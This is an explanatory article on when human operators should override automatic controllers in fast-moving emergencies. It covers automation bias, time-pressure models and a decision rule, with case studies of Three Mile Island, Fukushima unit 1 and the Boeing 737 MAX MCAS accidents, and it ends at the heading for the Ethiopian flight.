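# Human override of automated controllers during fast-moving emergencies

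## What overriding a controller means and how time limits it

In a human override, a person stops, reverses, vetoes, replaces or pre-empts what an automatic system does or recommends. Overrides matter most where automation does the routine work and people stand by for the rest, as in nuclear reactors, airliners, chemical plants, air-defence batteries and electricity grids. Engineers let people step in because automation sometimes fails or encounters a situation its designers did not foresee. But people also step in when the automation is working correctly, and doing so has made some serious accidents worse. In an emergency that lasts minutes or seconds, the person may have little time to find out whether the automation is handling the situation correctly.

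A controller is a system that measures a process and acts on it without waiting for a person. Examples include an autopilot that holds an aircraft's altitude and the equipment that keeps a generator's voltage at its set value. A protection system has the narrower job of tripping, disconnecting or starting equipment when a measurement crosses a set limit, such as starting a reactor's emergency cooling pumps when pressure is low. The operator is the person who supervises these systems, such as a pilot, reactor operator or grid dispatcher.

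### Three kinds of override

An operator can stop or reverse something that automation is already doing, as a pilot does by disconnecting the autopilot. An operator can also veto an automated recommendation before anyone carries it out, or act by hand where automation has done nothing. For example, a grid operator can cut off some customers when voltage is falling but has not yet reached the limit that would trigger a protection system.

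Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, similarly distinguishes interrupting a running process from rejecting a single decision. A driver interrupts a process by halting an automatic parking manoeuvre because a group of preschoolers is approaching. A plant operator rejects a decision by leaving a pump in place after an AI system reports that the pump needs replacing. Herrmann uses "intervention" only for temporary changes, after which the automation resumes. Override is broader and includes an emergency stop.

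The kinds of override differ in what happens while the person is still thinking. A running controller keeps acting, a recommendation that needs approval has no effect yet, and a process in which no automation has acted continues on its course. Designers can change this default. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) describes the choices using a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978). At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. At level 7, it acts first and informs people afterwards. An operator who is too busy to respond therefore blocks the action at level 5 but permits it at level 6.

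Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared these levels of automation in a computer simulation of a reactor emergency, the rupture of a steam generator tube. Inagaki reports that level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the sequence of tasks, while level 7 was best for the operator's mental workload.

### Four outcomes

For any kind of override, the operator either intervenes or does not, and the automation is either right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

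| | Automation is wrong | Automation is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator overrides** | Right override | Wrong override |
| **Operator accepts** | Wrong acceptance | Right acceptance |

The same grid underlies signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people or machines pick out a signal from noise. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* applies the theory to security scanning, where the four outcomes are a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. If the signal is a fault in the automation, a right override is a hit, a wrong acceptance is a miss and a wrong override is a false alarm. An operator who intervenes more readily without better evidence will therefore catch more faults but also interrupt more automation that was working properly.

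The grid sorts decisions by the facts, which the operator may not have had. If a gauge has stuck, a careful crew can read it correctly, reason soundly from it and still shut off a system that the plant needed. Conversely, rubber-stamping, which means approving automated output without any check that could have led to refusal, counts as a right acceptance whenever the automation happens to be correct. An investigator can therefore use hindsight only to judge whether the automation was in fact wrong, and has to ask separately whether the evidence the operator had at that moment favoured an override.

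The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) is a method for estimating how likely a crew is to fail at a given task. It warns that a crew may deliberately turn off an automated system because of a sincere but mistaken belief. Crews usually do this because they have competing goals or cannot fully work out the consequences.

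### Automation bias and the loss of practice

A well-studied cause of wrong acceptance is automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than the other evidence warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the automation did not report it. In a commission error, the operator follows an automated instruction that other available evidence contradicts. For example, an operator might follow an on-screen order to close a valve even though a gauge next to the screen shows that the tank downstream is already running dry. Measured rates of both errors vary widely between experiments.

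(The NRC uses the same two words differently. In its risk models an error of omission is a failure to take a needed action, and an error of commission is an action that disables something the plant needs, whether or not any automated advice was involved.)

Operators can also trust automation too little. Herrmann adopts definitions in which over-trust is more trust than the system's reliability justifies, and under-trust is less. General suspicion therefore cannot be the remedy for automation bias, because an operator with too little trust wastes effort on checking and makes the operator and system perform worse together.

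Even an operator who trusts the automation exactly as much as it deserves might still lack the skill or information to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. It describes a designer who regards people as unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, with little thought for how to support them. Those tasks include handling the rare emergencies that nobody knew how to program for.

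Operators' abilities decay while an automatic system runs the process. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the process oscillate around the target. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a novice again without noticing. Knowledge fades too, since people readily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge points out that manual takeover usually happens because something is wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less.

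She also notes that operators who are not in control lack the mental picture that people build up when they run a plant by hand, which covers what the plant is doing, what they expect it to do and what they plan to do next. This picture takes time to build. Operators of manual plants, she writes, might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm in an automated plant doesn't have that time, and anyone who must act quickly acts on minimal information.

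Watching for trouble is no easier. Research on vigilance has shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators write down readings does not solve this because, as Bainbridge remarks, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer also makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more variables, the person supervising it cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

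Automation can make even that judgement hard by hiding a fault while it grows. A controller that compensates for a disturbance keeps the measurements near normal until it can compensate no further. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes how this happened to a China Airlines 747 near California in February 1985. The aircraft lost its rightmost engine and began to roll right, and the autopilot countered by rolling left. The pilot had his hands off the controls while he looked for the cause, and he missed the few signs of what the autopilot was doing: a turned control wheel, a sideslip and falling speed. Nothing showed that the autopilot had reached its limit. The right wing dropped, and the pilot regained control at 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco. In 1994, an ATR-72 near Chicago had a similar problem when ice formed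 on its wings. The autopilot countered a tendency to turn right until it reached its limit and disconnected, as its designers had intended. The aircraft rolled sharply, and the surprised crew could not recover it.

Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Researchers still study the problem of automation that degrades with no outward sign. Tan et al. describe how operators then have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while they carry on with the task.

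*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies Bainbridge described had persisted even as technology became faster and more reliable. A later commentary, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), applies her reasoning to her own profession. It argues that specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability to suppress through training, procedures and more automation, yet few of those measures would work if people did not adapt them to circumstances. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice shows that automation makes it harder for people to take over, but not that they add nothing when they do. She thought that the most successful automated systems, which need the fewest interventions, might need the greatest investment in training.

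### Time available and time required

Even a skilled operator with good judgement will fail if they finish too late. The NRC method defines this limit with a timeline that starts with the event itself, such as a reactor trip, and ends when the action is "no longer beneficial", for instance because the core is already damaged. Operators can't respond until the equipment has produced a cue and they have acknowledged it, so the time available is what remains after those steps.

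The time required is how long people need to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the action. Carrying it out can include walking to the right part of the plant, collecting tools and putting on protective clothing. It helps to count the equipment's delay separately, since a valve takes time to close and a generator takes time to start however quickly somebody presses the button.

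Suppose a tank will overflow six minutes after operators acknowledge an alarm, and a typical crew needs one minute to find the relevant readings, two to diagnose the fault, half a minute to decide and half a minute to send the command. Those steps take four minutes, which leaves two for the valve to close. If it takes ninety seconds to close, the margin is thirty seconds.

Averages mislead here, because crews differ. The NRC staff note that most crews finish close to the median time while a small number need much longer, and for this reason they recommend a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail on the slow side. The chance of failing through lack of time, which they write as P<sub>t</sub>, is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available:

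P<sub>t</sub> = P(T<sub>required</sub> > T<sub>available</sub>)

In the tank example, suppose the median crew takes four minutes to send the command and one crew in twenty takes more than about nine. If these times follow a lognormal distribution, about 79% of crews would send the command within six minutes. But the slow valve adds a delay of ninety seconds, so the command has to go out within four and a half minutes, and only about 59% of crews would manage that.

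Bainbridge sorted emergencies by speed. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can safely run without intervention for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they no longer need to think. Failures that unfold within a few seconds, without earlier warning, are too fast for any crew and need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. The final collapse in the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was at the fast end of this range.

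### A rule for deciding

Probability, time and consequences can go into one calculation. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, published a criterion for choosing whether a person or a machine should have the job of detecting failures. It needs the prior probability of a failure, the rates at which the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. The choice with the better expected value wins. An operator in the middle of an emergency faces a narrower question, whether to override now, and a simpler rule in the same spirit covers it. Override if

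*p* × *q* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the automation is wrong, given everything the operator can see, and *q* is the probability of finishing in time. Sheridan and Parasuraman's list does not include *q*, which equals 1 − P<sub>t</sub> in the notation above. *B* is the loss that a successful override avoids, and *C* is the harm that a wrong override does. The left side is the average gain from intervening, and the right side is the average damage.

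In an invented example, the automation is wrong in 2% of situations of a certain type, and an instrument shows a reading that is 20 times as likely when the automation is wrong as when it is right. Out of 1,000 such situations, 20 involve a fault and 980 do not. If the reading appears in 80% of the faulty cases and 4% of the sound ones, it appears 16 times with a fault and about 39 times without, so *p* is 16 out of 55, or roughly 29%. The reading is strong evidence of a fault, and many people would take it as near proof, but faults are rare enough that the automation is still probably right.

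With *p* at 29%, a person who is certain to succeed in time should override only if *B* exceeds about 2.5 times *C*. If the person has an even chance of succeeding in time, *B* must exceed about 4.9 times *C*. The required ratio grows without limit as *q* falls towards zero, so a person who cannot finish in time has no reason to risk a wrong override.

If the loss at stake is ten times the harm of a wrong override, the operator should override at once, even though about seven in ten such overrides will turn out to be wrong. A reviewer who counted only outcomes would rate the operator's record as very poor, even though the operator decided well every time.

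The rule also helps an operator decide whether to check before overriding, a question that comes up in almost every emergency. When checking takes time, it becomes less worthwhile as the loss at stake grows. Suppose a second, independent instrument is as informative as the one already showing a fault, but reading it cuts the chance of finishing in time from 100% to 50%. If *B* is twice *C*, an immediate override loses slightly on average, while checking first and overriding only on confirmation gains about 0.2 *C*, so checking is worth the delay. If *B* is ten times *C*, an immediate override gains about 2.2 *C* on average, and checking first reduces that to about 1.1 *C*.

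The rule treats a late override as harmless, but acting late may make matters worse. It also assumes that a person who acts in time acts correctly. The NRC assigns one probability to running out of time and another to errors of thought and execution, and it counts time pressure as a cause of those errors. The rule also leaves out partial measures, such as reducing a flow instead of stopping it, and actions that the operator can undo a minute later. Small reversible steps are often worth trying at values of *p* that would never justify a shutdown. Expected value may also be the wrong standard when one of the outcomes is a catastrophe, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria.

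The example also treats the quality of the evidence as fixed, but operators change how they watch in response to the alarms they get. *Systems with Human Monitors* modelled an automatic monitor and a person as one detection system and found that the system's performance depended heavily on how the two interacted. Designers usually set the alarm threshold that gives the best results for the automatic monitor alone, but in the model that setting did not give the best results for the pair.

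Nobody multiplies probabilities in an emergency, so the rule is more useful beforehand, to people who write override criteria, meaning measurable conditions under which an operator may or must intervene. V1, the takeoff decision speed in aviation, is a good example. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot rejects the takeoff, and if it fails at or above V1, the pilot continues and then makes an emergency landing. V1 is set before the aircraft starts to roll and accounts for weight, runway length and whether the aircraft can climb with one engine out.

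Even with the arithmetic done, the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to close the throttles. Inagaki modelled this choice, including false alerts, misread situations, hesitation and a penalty for late decisions. Expected loss was lowest when the pilot decided at speeds far below V1 and the computer decided very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine had really failed. Between those speeds, the best choice depended on the circumstances. Pilots can find the alert hard to interpret because the same "engine failure" message means stop before V1 and go after it. Inagaki, Takae and Moray found in experiments that clearer displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass between person and computer.

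## Three Mile Island operators cut back needed emergency cooling

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back emergency cooling pumps that had started automatically and that the reactor needed, and the core overheated. The operators had no criterion as clear as a pilot's V1 for stopping the cooling.

### What the pressurizer level normally shows

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurized-water reactor, in which pumps push water past the hot fuel and around a closed loop. The heated water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the reactor shuts down, so the fuel must stay covered with water.

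Water in the loop reaches about 600°F (315°C). It stays liquid only because the pressure is roughly 2,200 pounds per square inch (psi), about 150 times that of the atmosphere. The pressurizer, a tank connected to the loop with water at the bottom and steam at the top, maintains this pressure. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), John Kemeny, who chaired the presidential commission on the accident, compared the arrangement to a pressure cooker. He explained that operators learn to keep watching the water level in the pressurizer, because a high enough level means the reactor has enough water and a low level means it needs more.

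This works as long as the pressurizer holds the only steam in the loop. If water boils elsewhere, the steam pushes liquid into the pressurizer, so the level there can rise while the loop is losing water. A leak at the top of the pressurizer causes this by lowering the pressure until the hot water boils.

### The first two and a half hours

The accident began at about 4 a.m., while some of the crew were repairing the equipment that cleans the feedwater. The feedwater pumps stopped, the turbine tripped, and pressure in the loop rose because the steam generators were removing less heat. Within six seconds, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened at 2,255 psi, as designed. The reactor shut down automatically a few seconds later and the pressure fell. By about 15 seconds, the pressure was low enough for the valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. These times come from the preliminary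 chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident.

Three backup feedwater pumps also started automatically, but their discharge valves were closed, so no water reached the steam generators until operators opened the valves eight minutes into the accident.

At two minutes the pressure dropped to 1,600 psi, and the protection system started high-pressure injection, a set of pumps that force water into the loop. By then the pressurizer level had been rising quickly for about a minute. Operators stopped one injection pump at about four and a half minutes and a second at about ten and a half minutes. The NRC's early notice, *Reactor Scram Followed by a Safety Injection at Three Mile Island*, gives a single time for the shutdown, about five minutes after injection began. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three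 Mile Island* found that the crew cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

At six minutes the pressure reached a low of 1,350 psi. The water leaving the reactor was at 584°F, the boiling point at that pressure, and began to turn to steam. The operators restarted an injection pump at 11 or 12 minutes, but for the next few hours they ran the injection system only on and off, apparently still guided by the pressurizer level.

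The large pumps that circulate water around the loop then began to vibrate. To save them from damage, the operators shut down one pair 75 minutes into the accident and the other at 100 minutes. Water could still have circulated without the pumps because hot water rises, but pockets of steam prevented this. The core began to heat up between 105 and 120 minutes into the accident. At about 140 minutes, an operator stopped the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line as the relief valve.

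The commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods and that the accident would cost at least $1 billion. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million stayed in the loop. The commission also concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the crew had left injection running, even with the relief valve stuck open. The crew was therefore wrong to override the system by cutting injection back.

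### Why stopping the pumps looked right

Training had conditioned the operators to keep the water in the pressurizer at a specified level, and they feared that the plant was "going solid", meaning filling completely with water. A full loop has no steam to cushion changes in volume, and water barely compresses, so a little more injection or a slight warming can raise the pressure sharply.

The operators also had a reason to rule out a leak, because a control panel light indicated that the relief valve was closed. In fact, the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant unless someone closed the block valve.

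More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged alarms ran more than an hour behind. The NRC's licensing reviews had concentrated on large pipe breaks, although a 1974 reactor safety study had shown that small breaks were much more likely.

The level gauge seems to have worked. EG&G Idaho, a contractor that later examined whether the gauge's readings were valid, reported that the level behaved very similarly in experiments that reproduced the accident. The crew mistakenly took a high level in one tank to mean that the loop was full.

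Falling pressure was evidence against this reading. If the pumps had been overfilling a sealed loop, they would have squeezed the steam in the pressurizer and raised the pressure. The rising water level could not settle the question, because either overfilling or a leak at the top of the pressurizer could cause it. More signs of a leak followed. A pump that drains the floor of the reactor building started at seven and a half minutes, and at 15 minutes a safety disk burst on the tank that collects the relief valve's discharge. The case for stopping injection was therefore much weaker at 15 minutes than it had seemed at four and a half, although a crew surrounded by alarms might not have put these signs together.

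The commission faulted both the crew's actions and the training that had left them unprepared. The shift supervisor at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant during a similar event in 1977 places more of the blame on training. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he agrees that the accident would have had no serious consequences if the crew had left injection on. But he argues that their training, made worse by tunnel vision and bad procedures, had taught them to turn it off when they saw those symptoms.

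### A similar event at Davis-Besse and a warning that went nowhere

Events at his own plant, Davis-Besse, support him. Babcock & Wilcox made the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse's relief valve received nine open and close signals in 40 seconds and then stuck open, according to an NRC record of the event. The valve's control circuit was missing a relay, according to NRC files on the causes of such events. An operator shut the reactor down, and 70 seconds later the pressure reached 1,600 psi and injection started automatically.

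The pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators stopped injection. Devanney points out in *A Little Background* that they had no direct indication that the relief valve was still open. The NRC recorded that pressure dropped from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes. The crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the event did no serious harm. Two crews at different plants had now stopped injection for the same reason, so individual carelessness is an unlikely explanation for either decision.

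Bert Dunn managed emergency cooling analysis at Babcock & Wilcox. On 9 February 1978, more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, he sent the company's licensing manager a memo about an incident at Davis-Besse. In the memo, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) explained that the plant kept losing water for 20 to 30 minutes after the operators stopped the injection pumps, even though the pressurizer showed a high level. The level then collapsed, and they had to restart injection. Davis-Besse had been running at only 9% power with little-used fuel. Dunn warned that it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core.

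He proposed that operators should be allowed to stop high-pressure injection in only two cases. In the first, the low-pressure pumps had been running stably for ten minutes and delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps could. In the second, pressure had returned to its normal 2,200 or 2,250 psi and the water leaving the reactor was no hotter than normal. Water at 2,200 psi boils at about 650°F, so if the normal temperature is 605°F, the water in the second case would be about 45 degrees below boiling.

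The rule would have forbidden the operators at Three Mile Island from stopping the first pump, because the pressure was below 1,600 psi and still falling, and the low-pressure pumps were not supplying water.

Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor the NRC passed the correct instructions to the plants before the accident. The Kemeny Commission questioned Dunn and his colleague Joseph Kelly about memos on what to tell customers about injection. It found that an NRC official had also pointed out the likely operator error in January 1978. It also found that an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, had analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure. Nobody notified the utilities in either case.

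### Conditions for stopping injection

In its bulletin of 5 April 1979, the NRC told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety features. On 21 April, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) added an exception for cases in which keeping those features running would make the plant unsafe. Its example was injection that threatened the reactor vessel, the thick steel container around the core. Cold water stresses the hot steel by cooling the inside faster than the outside, and high pressure adds to that stress.

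Both bulletins set out when operators could stop high-pressure injection. Under the main set of conditions, the pumps had to run for at least 20 minutes, which prevents operators from mistaking a brief improvement for a lasting recovery. The operators at Three Mile Island had stopped the first pump after about two and a half minutes of injection.

After those 20 minutes, the water in every hot leg and cold leg, the pipes that carry it out of the reactor and back, also had to be at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. This margin, called subcooling, keeps operators from mistaking a high pressurizer level for a full loop, because water that far below boiling cannot be producing the steam that pushes the level up. Three Mile Island would have failed this test between 20 minutes and an hour into the accident, when the loop was at about 1,015 psi and 550°F and had no subcooling.

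The requirement to check every leg matters because one cool pipe can be misleading. When the core at Three Mile Island began to heat up, the hot-leg temperature rose past 620°F and off the scale, while the cold-leg temperature fell to 150°F because cold injection water was flowing into it. An operator who looked only at the cold leg would have thought cooling was going well.

If the plant lost the 50-degree margin after operators stopped the pumps, they had to restart them. This rule prevented a crew from treating one good set of readings as the end of the emergency. Dunn had warned that injection might match the reactor's heat at one moment and fall short later, because the pumps deliver less water when the pressure rises.

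The rule also allowed operators to cut back emergency cooling if both low-pressure pumps were delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute each and conditions had been stable for 20 minutes. It required measured flow so that the crew would not assume a running pump was supplying water. The backup feedwater pumps at Three Mile Island had run for several minutes against closed valves.

The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) extended much the same rule to reactors made by Westinghouse. At some of those plants, engineers had built the operators' misreading into the automation. The protection systems started injection only when pressurizer pressure and level were both low, so a leak like the one at Three Mile Island might not have started it. The NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 79-06A (Revision No. 1)* (1979) dealt with the instruction to these plants to put the low-level signal in its tripped state, so that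 low pressure alone would start injection. Forbidding overrides would not have helped in that case, because there would have been no automatic injection to override.

### Procedures based on symptoms

Under older emergency procedures, a crew first decided what had happened, such as a pipe break or a loss of feedwater, and then opened the procedure for that event. If the diagnosis was wrong, they followed the wrong procedure. The Three Mile Island crew thought the relief valve had closed, so they had little reason to follow instructions for a leak.

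After the accident, the industry moved to symptom-based procedures, which tell operators how to respond to readings that show whether the core is getting enough cooling, whatever the cause. An operator who sees too little subcooling keeps injection running and can look for the leak afterwards.

Today's conditions for stopping injection follow this approach. *ES-1.1*, an unofficial training guide from samsinn-wikis, lists four conditions that must all hold at once. The table compares them with the situation at Three Mile Island when the operators stopped the first pump.

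| Condition for stopping | Misreading it prevents | Three Mile Island at 4½ minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Water is far enough below its boiling point (30°F in the guide) | A high pressurizer level means a full loop | Margin disappearing, and gone by six minutes |
| At least one undamaged steam generator is receiving feedwater | Running pumps mean that heat is leaving the reactor | Pumps running, but valves closed |
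| Pressure is stable or rising | A rising level means too much water, not a leak | Falling from 1,600 towards 1,350 psi |
| Pressurizer level is on the scale and recoverable | A gauge at the end of its range still gives a measurement | Off the top of the scale |

The crew would not have needed to work out what the relief valve was doing to see that they should leave the pumps on. If operators stop injection and then lose any of the four conditions, they must restart it at once, as in the 1979 rule.

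Crews monitor some conditions throughout a procedure so that they don't miss a change while busy with one step. Salem Unit 1's *SGTR with LOCA*, an emergency procedure from a plant in New Jersey, lists subcooling and pressurizer level in a "continuous action summary" for this purpose. Procedures still cannot cover every situation, and researchers have used simulators to study when crews follow or depart from them.

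### How long designers must give the operator

Conditions for stopping a system protect against people who act too soon. When designing a plant, nuclear engineers also have to allow for people acting too late. In a safety analysis, they calculate whether the reactor would survive a given accident. They may "credit" an operator's action, or count on it in the calculation, only if the operator would have enough time to take it. If the action is needed sooner, the designers have to automate it or change the system.

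In 1978, when existing plants already relied on operators for some urgent tasks, the NRC wanted a time criterion for such tasks that would also determine when they had to be automated. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, some reactors needed operators to realign the emergency cooling system by hand after a pipe break, and the time they had depended on the size of the break.

The industry standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 supplies such criteria. The 1984 edition, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, covered how to determine whether operators could perform an action or a protection system had to. The 1994 edition, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, set time requirements that designers had to meet before counting on operators to perform an action. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria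 for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate, track and document these times. In South Korea, licensing analyses of accidents other than coolant leaks assume that operators do nothing to help for the first 30 minutes. Some engineers there consider this too cautious for the more frequent and less serious events.

A time standard keeps P<sub>t</sub> small by keeping the time available comfortably longer than the time required, but it does not stop anyone from acting sooner. A designer who assumed no human help for the first 20 minutes at Three Mile Island would have calculated correctly that automatic injection could protect the core, but the operators could still have turned it off four and a half minutes into the accident.

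### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1

Operators in Japan also stopped an automatic cooling system, but they did so to comply with a written limit. Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant had an isolation condenser, which turns steam from the reactor back into water and returns it to the reactor. According to the American Nuclear Society, this system can remove decay heat without alternating-current power. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off the plant's outside power, and backup diesel generators started within about a minute. The condenser was running after the earthquake.

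The condenser cooled the reactor quickly. The plant's rules limited cooling to 55°C an hour, to protect the reactor from the stress of a sudden temperature change. According to a timeline from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, the pressure was below 5 megapascals by 15:03, 17 minutes after the earthquake. If the pressure had started near the usual 7 megapascals, the water's boiling point had dropped by at least 22°C, which should have taken at least 24 minutes under the limit. The operators closed valves to stop the condenser, intending to hold the pressure between 6 and 7 megapascals.

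About half an hour later the tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out the diesel generators and the batteries. The crew could no longer operate the condenser's valves normally from the control room or see whether they were open. Two months later, The Japan Times' *Reactor worker error comes to light* (2011) reported that the condenser had been down for about three hours, which might have contributed to the meltdown. The report overturned the government's earlier conclusion that the condenser had worked normally that day.

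"Worker error" is a poor description of the Fukushima operators' decision to close the condenser valves at 15:03. At Three Mile Island, falling pressure contradicted the crew's belief that the loop was too full, whereas the Fukushima operators had correct readings and understood them. Their reactor was cooling faster than the rules allowed, and with the diesels running, they could expect to reopen the valves whenever they needed the condenser. The cooling limit was based on stress on the reactor and did not account for the chance that the plant would lose the power needed to reopen the valves.

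## Three Boeing 737 MAX crews facing the same kind of fault

The crews at Three Mile Island and Fukushima stopped cooling systems that their reactors turned out to need. By contrast, between October 2018 and March 2019, three Boeing 737 MAX crews needed to override an automatic function that was repeatedly pushing the nose down because of a wrong sensor reading. The right way to do this was with two switches on the console between the pilots. One crew used the switches and landed safely, another never used them and crashed, and the third used them within 40 seconds but still crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

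### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found in tests that the engines and their housings tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this nose-up tendency.

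MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots control pitch from moment to moment by pushing or pulling the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabilizer. They then adjust, or trim, the stabilizer so that they no longer have to hold the column. If the stabilizer is badly trimmed, they have to keep pulling hard on the column.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) describes the original MCAS logic. MCAS activated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, the surfaces that extend from the wing for takeoff and landing, were fully retracted, but it needed a high reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. It then moved the stabilizer for up to about ten seconds, pushing the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement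 with electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS activated again.

Because the faulty sensor's reading stayed high, the cycle kept repeating. On the Ethiopian flight, one nine-second activation moved the stabilizer by 2.5 units, on a scale where the takeoff setting was 5.6 and zero was fully nose down. A pilot who reversed only 1.5 units after each such activation would be five units out of trim after five cycles.

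The two cutout switches stopped MCAS by disconnecting the electric motor that moved the stabilizer. This also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they could trim only by turning a wheel by hand. Under Boeing's checklist for a runaway stabilizer, pilots were to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set the switches to cutout and trim by hand.

### Lion Air flight 043

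On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. As the aircraft took off for Jakarta that evening, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on for the rest of the flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings were also lower than the first officer's.

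When the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. After this happened several more times, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the switches to cutout. Moving them back to normal served as a quick test of whether they controlled the fault, and the problem returned almost at once. He set them to cutout again, and the crew trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta.

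A third pilot was in the cockpit. *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (Swaragita, 2019) reported that he was qualified on the 737 MAX 8 and that the KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, had interviewed him. Press reports credited him with diagnosing the fault and telling the crew to cut power to the trim motor. The NTSB account mentions only the crew's actions, so his exact contribution is uncertain. He was at least free to watch the trim wheel turn while the other two flew, worked through three checklists and talked to controllers. If he did diagnose the fault, the flight is weak evidence of how an ordinary crew of two would have coped.

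The crew also knew that the sensor had been replaced, and the KNKT thought this "may have helped" them, according to FlightGlobal. The investigators called the captain's decision to continue to Jakarta with the stick shaker running "highly unusual".

After landing, the crew reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the system that gives the controls their feel. They did not report the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. According to the summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), nobody fixed the fault after this incomplete entry.

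### Lion Air flight 610

The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning with a new crew, and the stick shaker started as the nose lifted. The first officer called out the airspeed and altitude disagreements and asked an air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude. The captain told the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond.

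Just under two minutes after takeoff, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS activated for ten seconds, moving the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again. Eleven seconds after the activation began, the crew started trimming nose up for five seconds, which recovered 0.9 of the 2.3 units lost.

After another activation, the crew flew with the flaps out for almost two minutes, during which MCAS could not operate. The aircraft's manuals did not mention MCAS, so the crew had no way of knowing that the flaps were stopping it, and they retracted the flaps. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times.

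The crew countered nearly all of these activations with electric trim but did not fully counter the last few. *What The Lion Air Report Tells Us About MAX, Crew And Maintenance* (2019) describes how the captain handed control to the first officer without discussing how hard the aircraft was to control or how often it needed nose-up trim. The crew started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds but never turned to the one for a runaway stabilizer. The aircraft hit the sea about nine minutes after the first activation, killing all 189 people aboard.

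Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next could not. The replaced sensor and the third pilot may partly explain the difference. The repeated trimming may also have given the second crew less reason to look for a cause, because each correction restored near-normal flight for a few seconds.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

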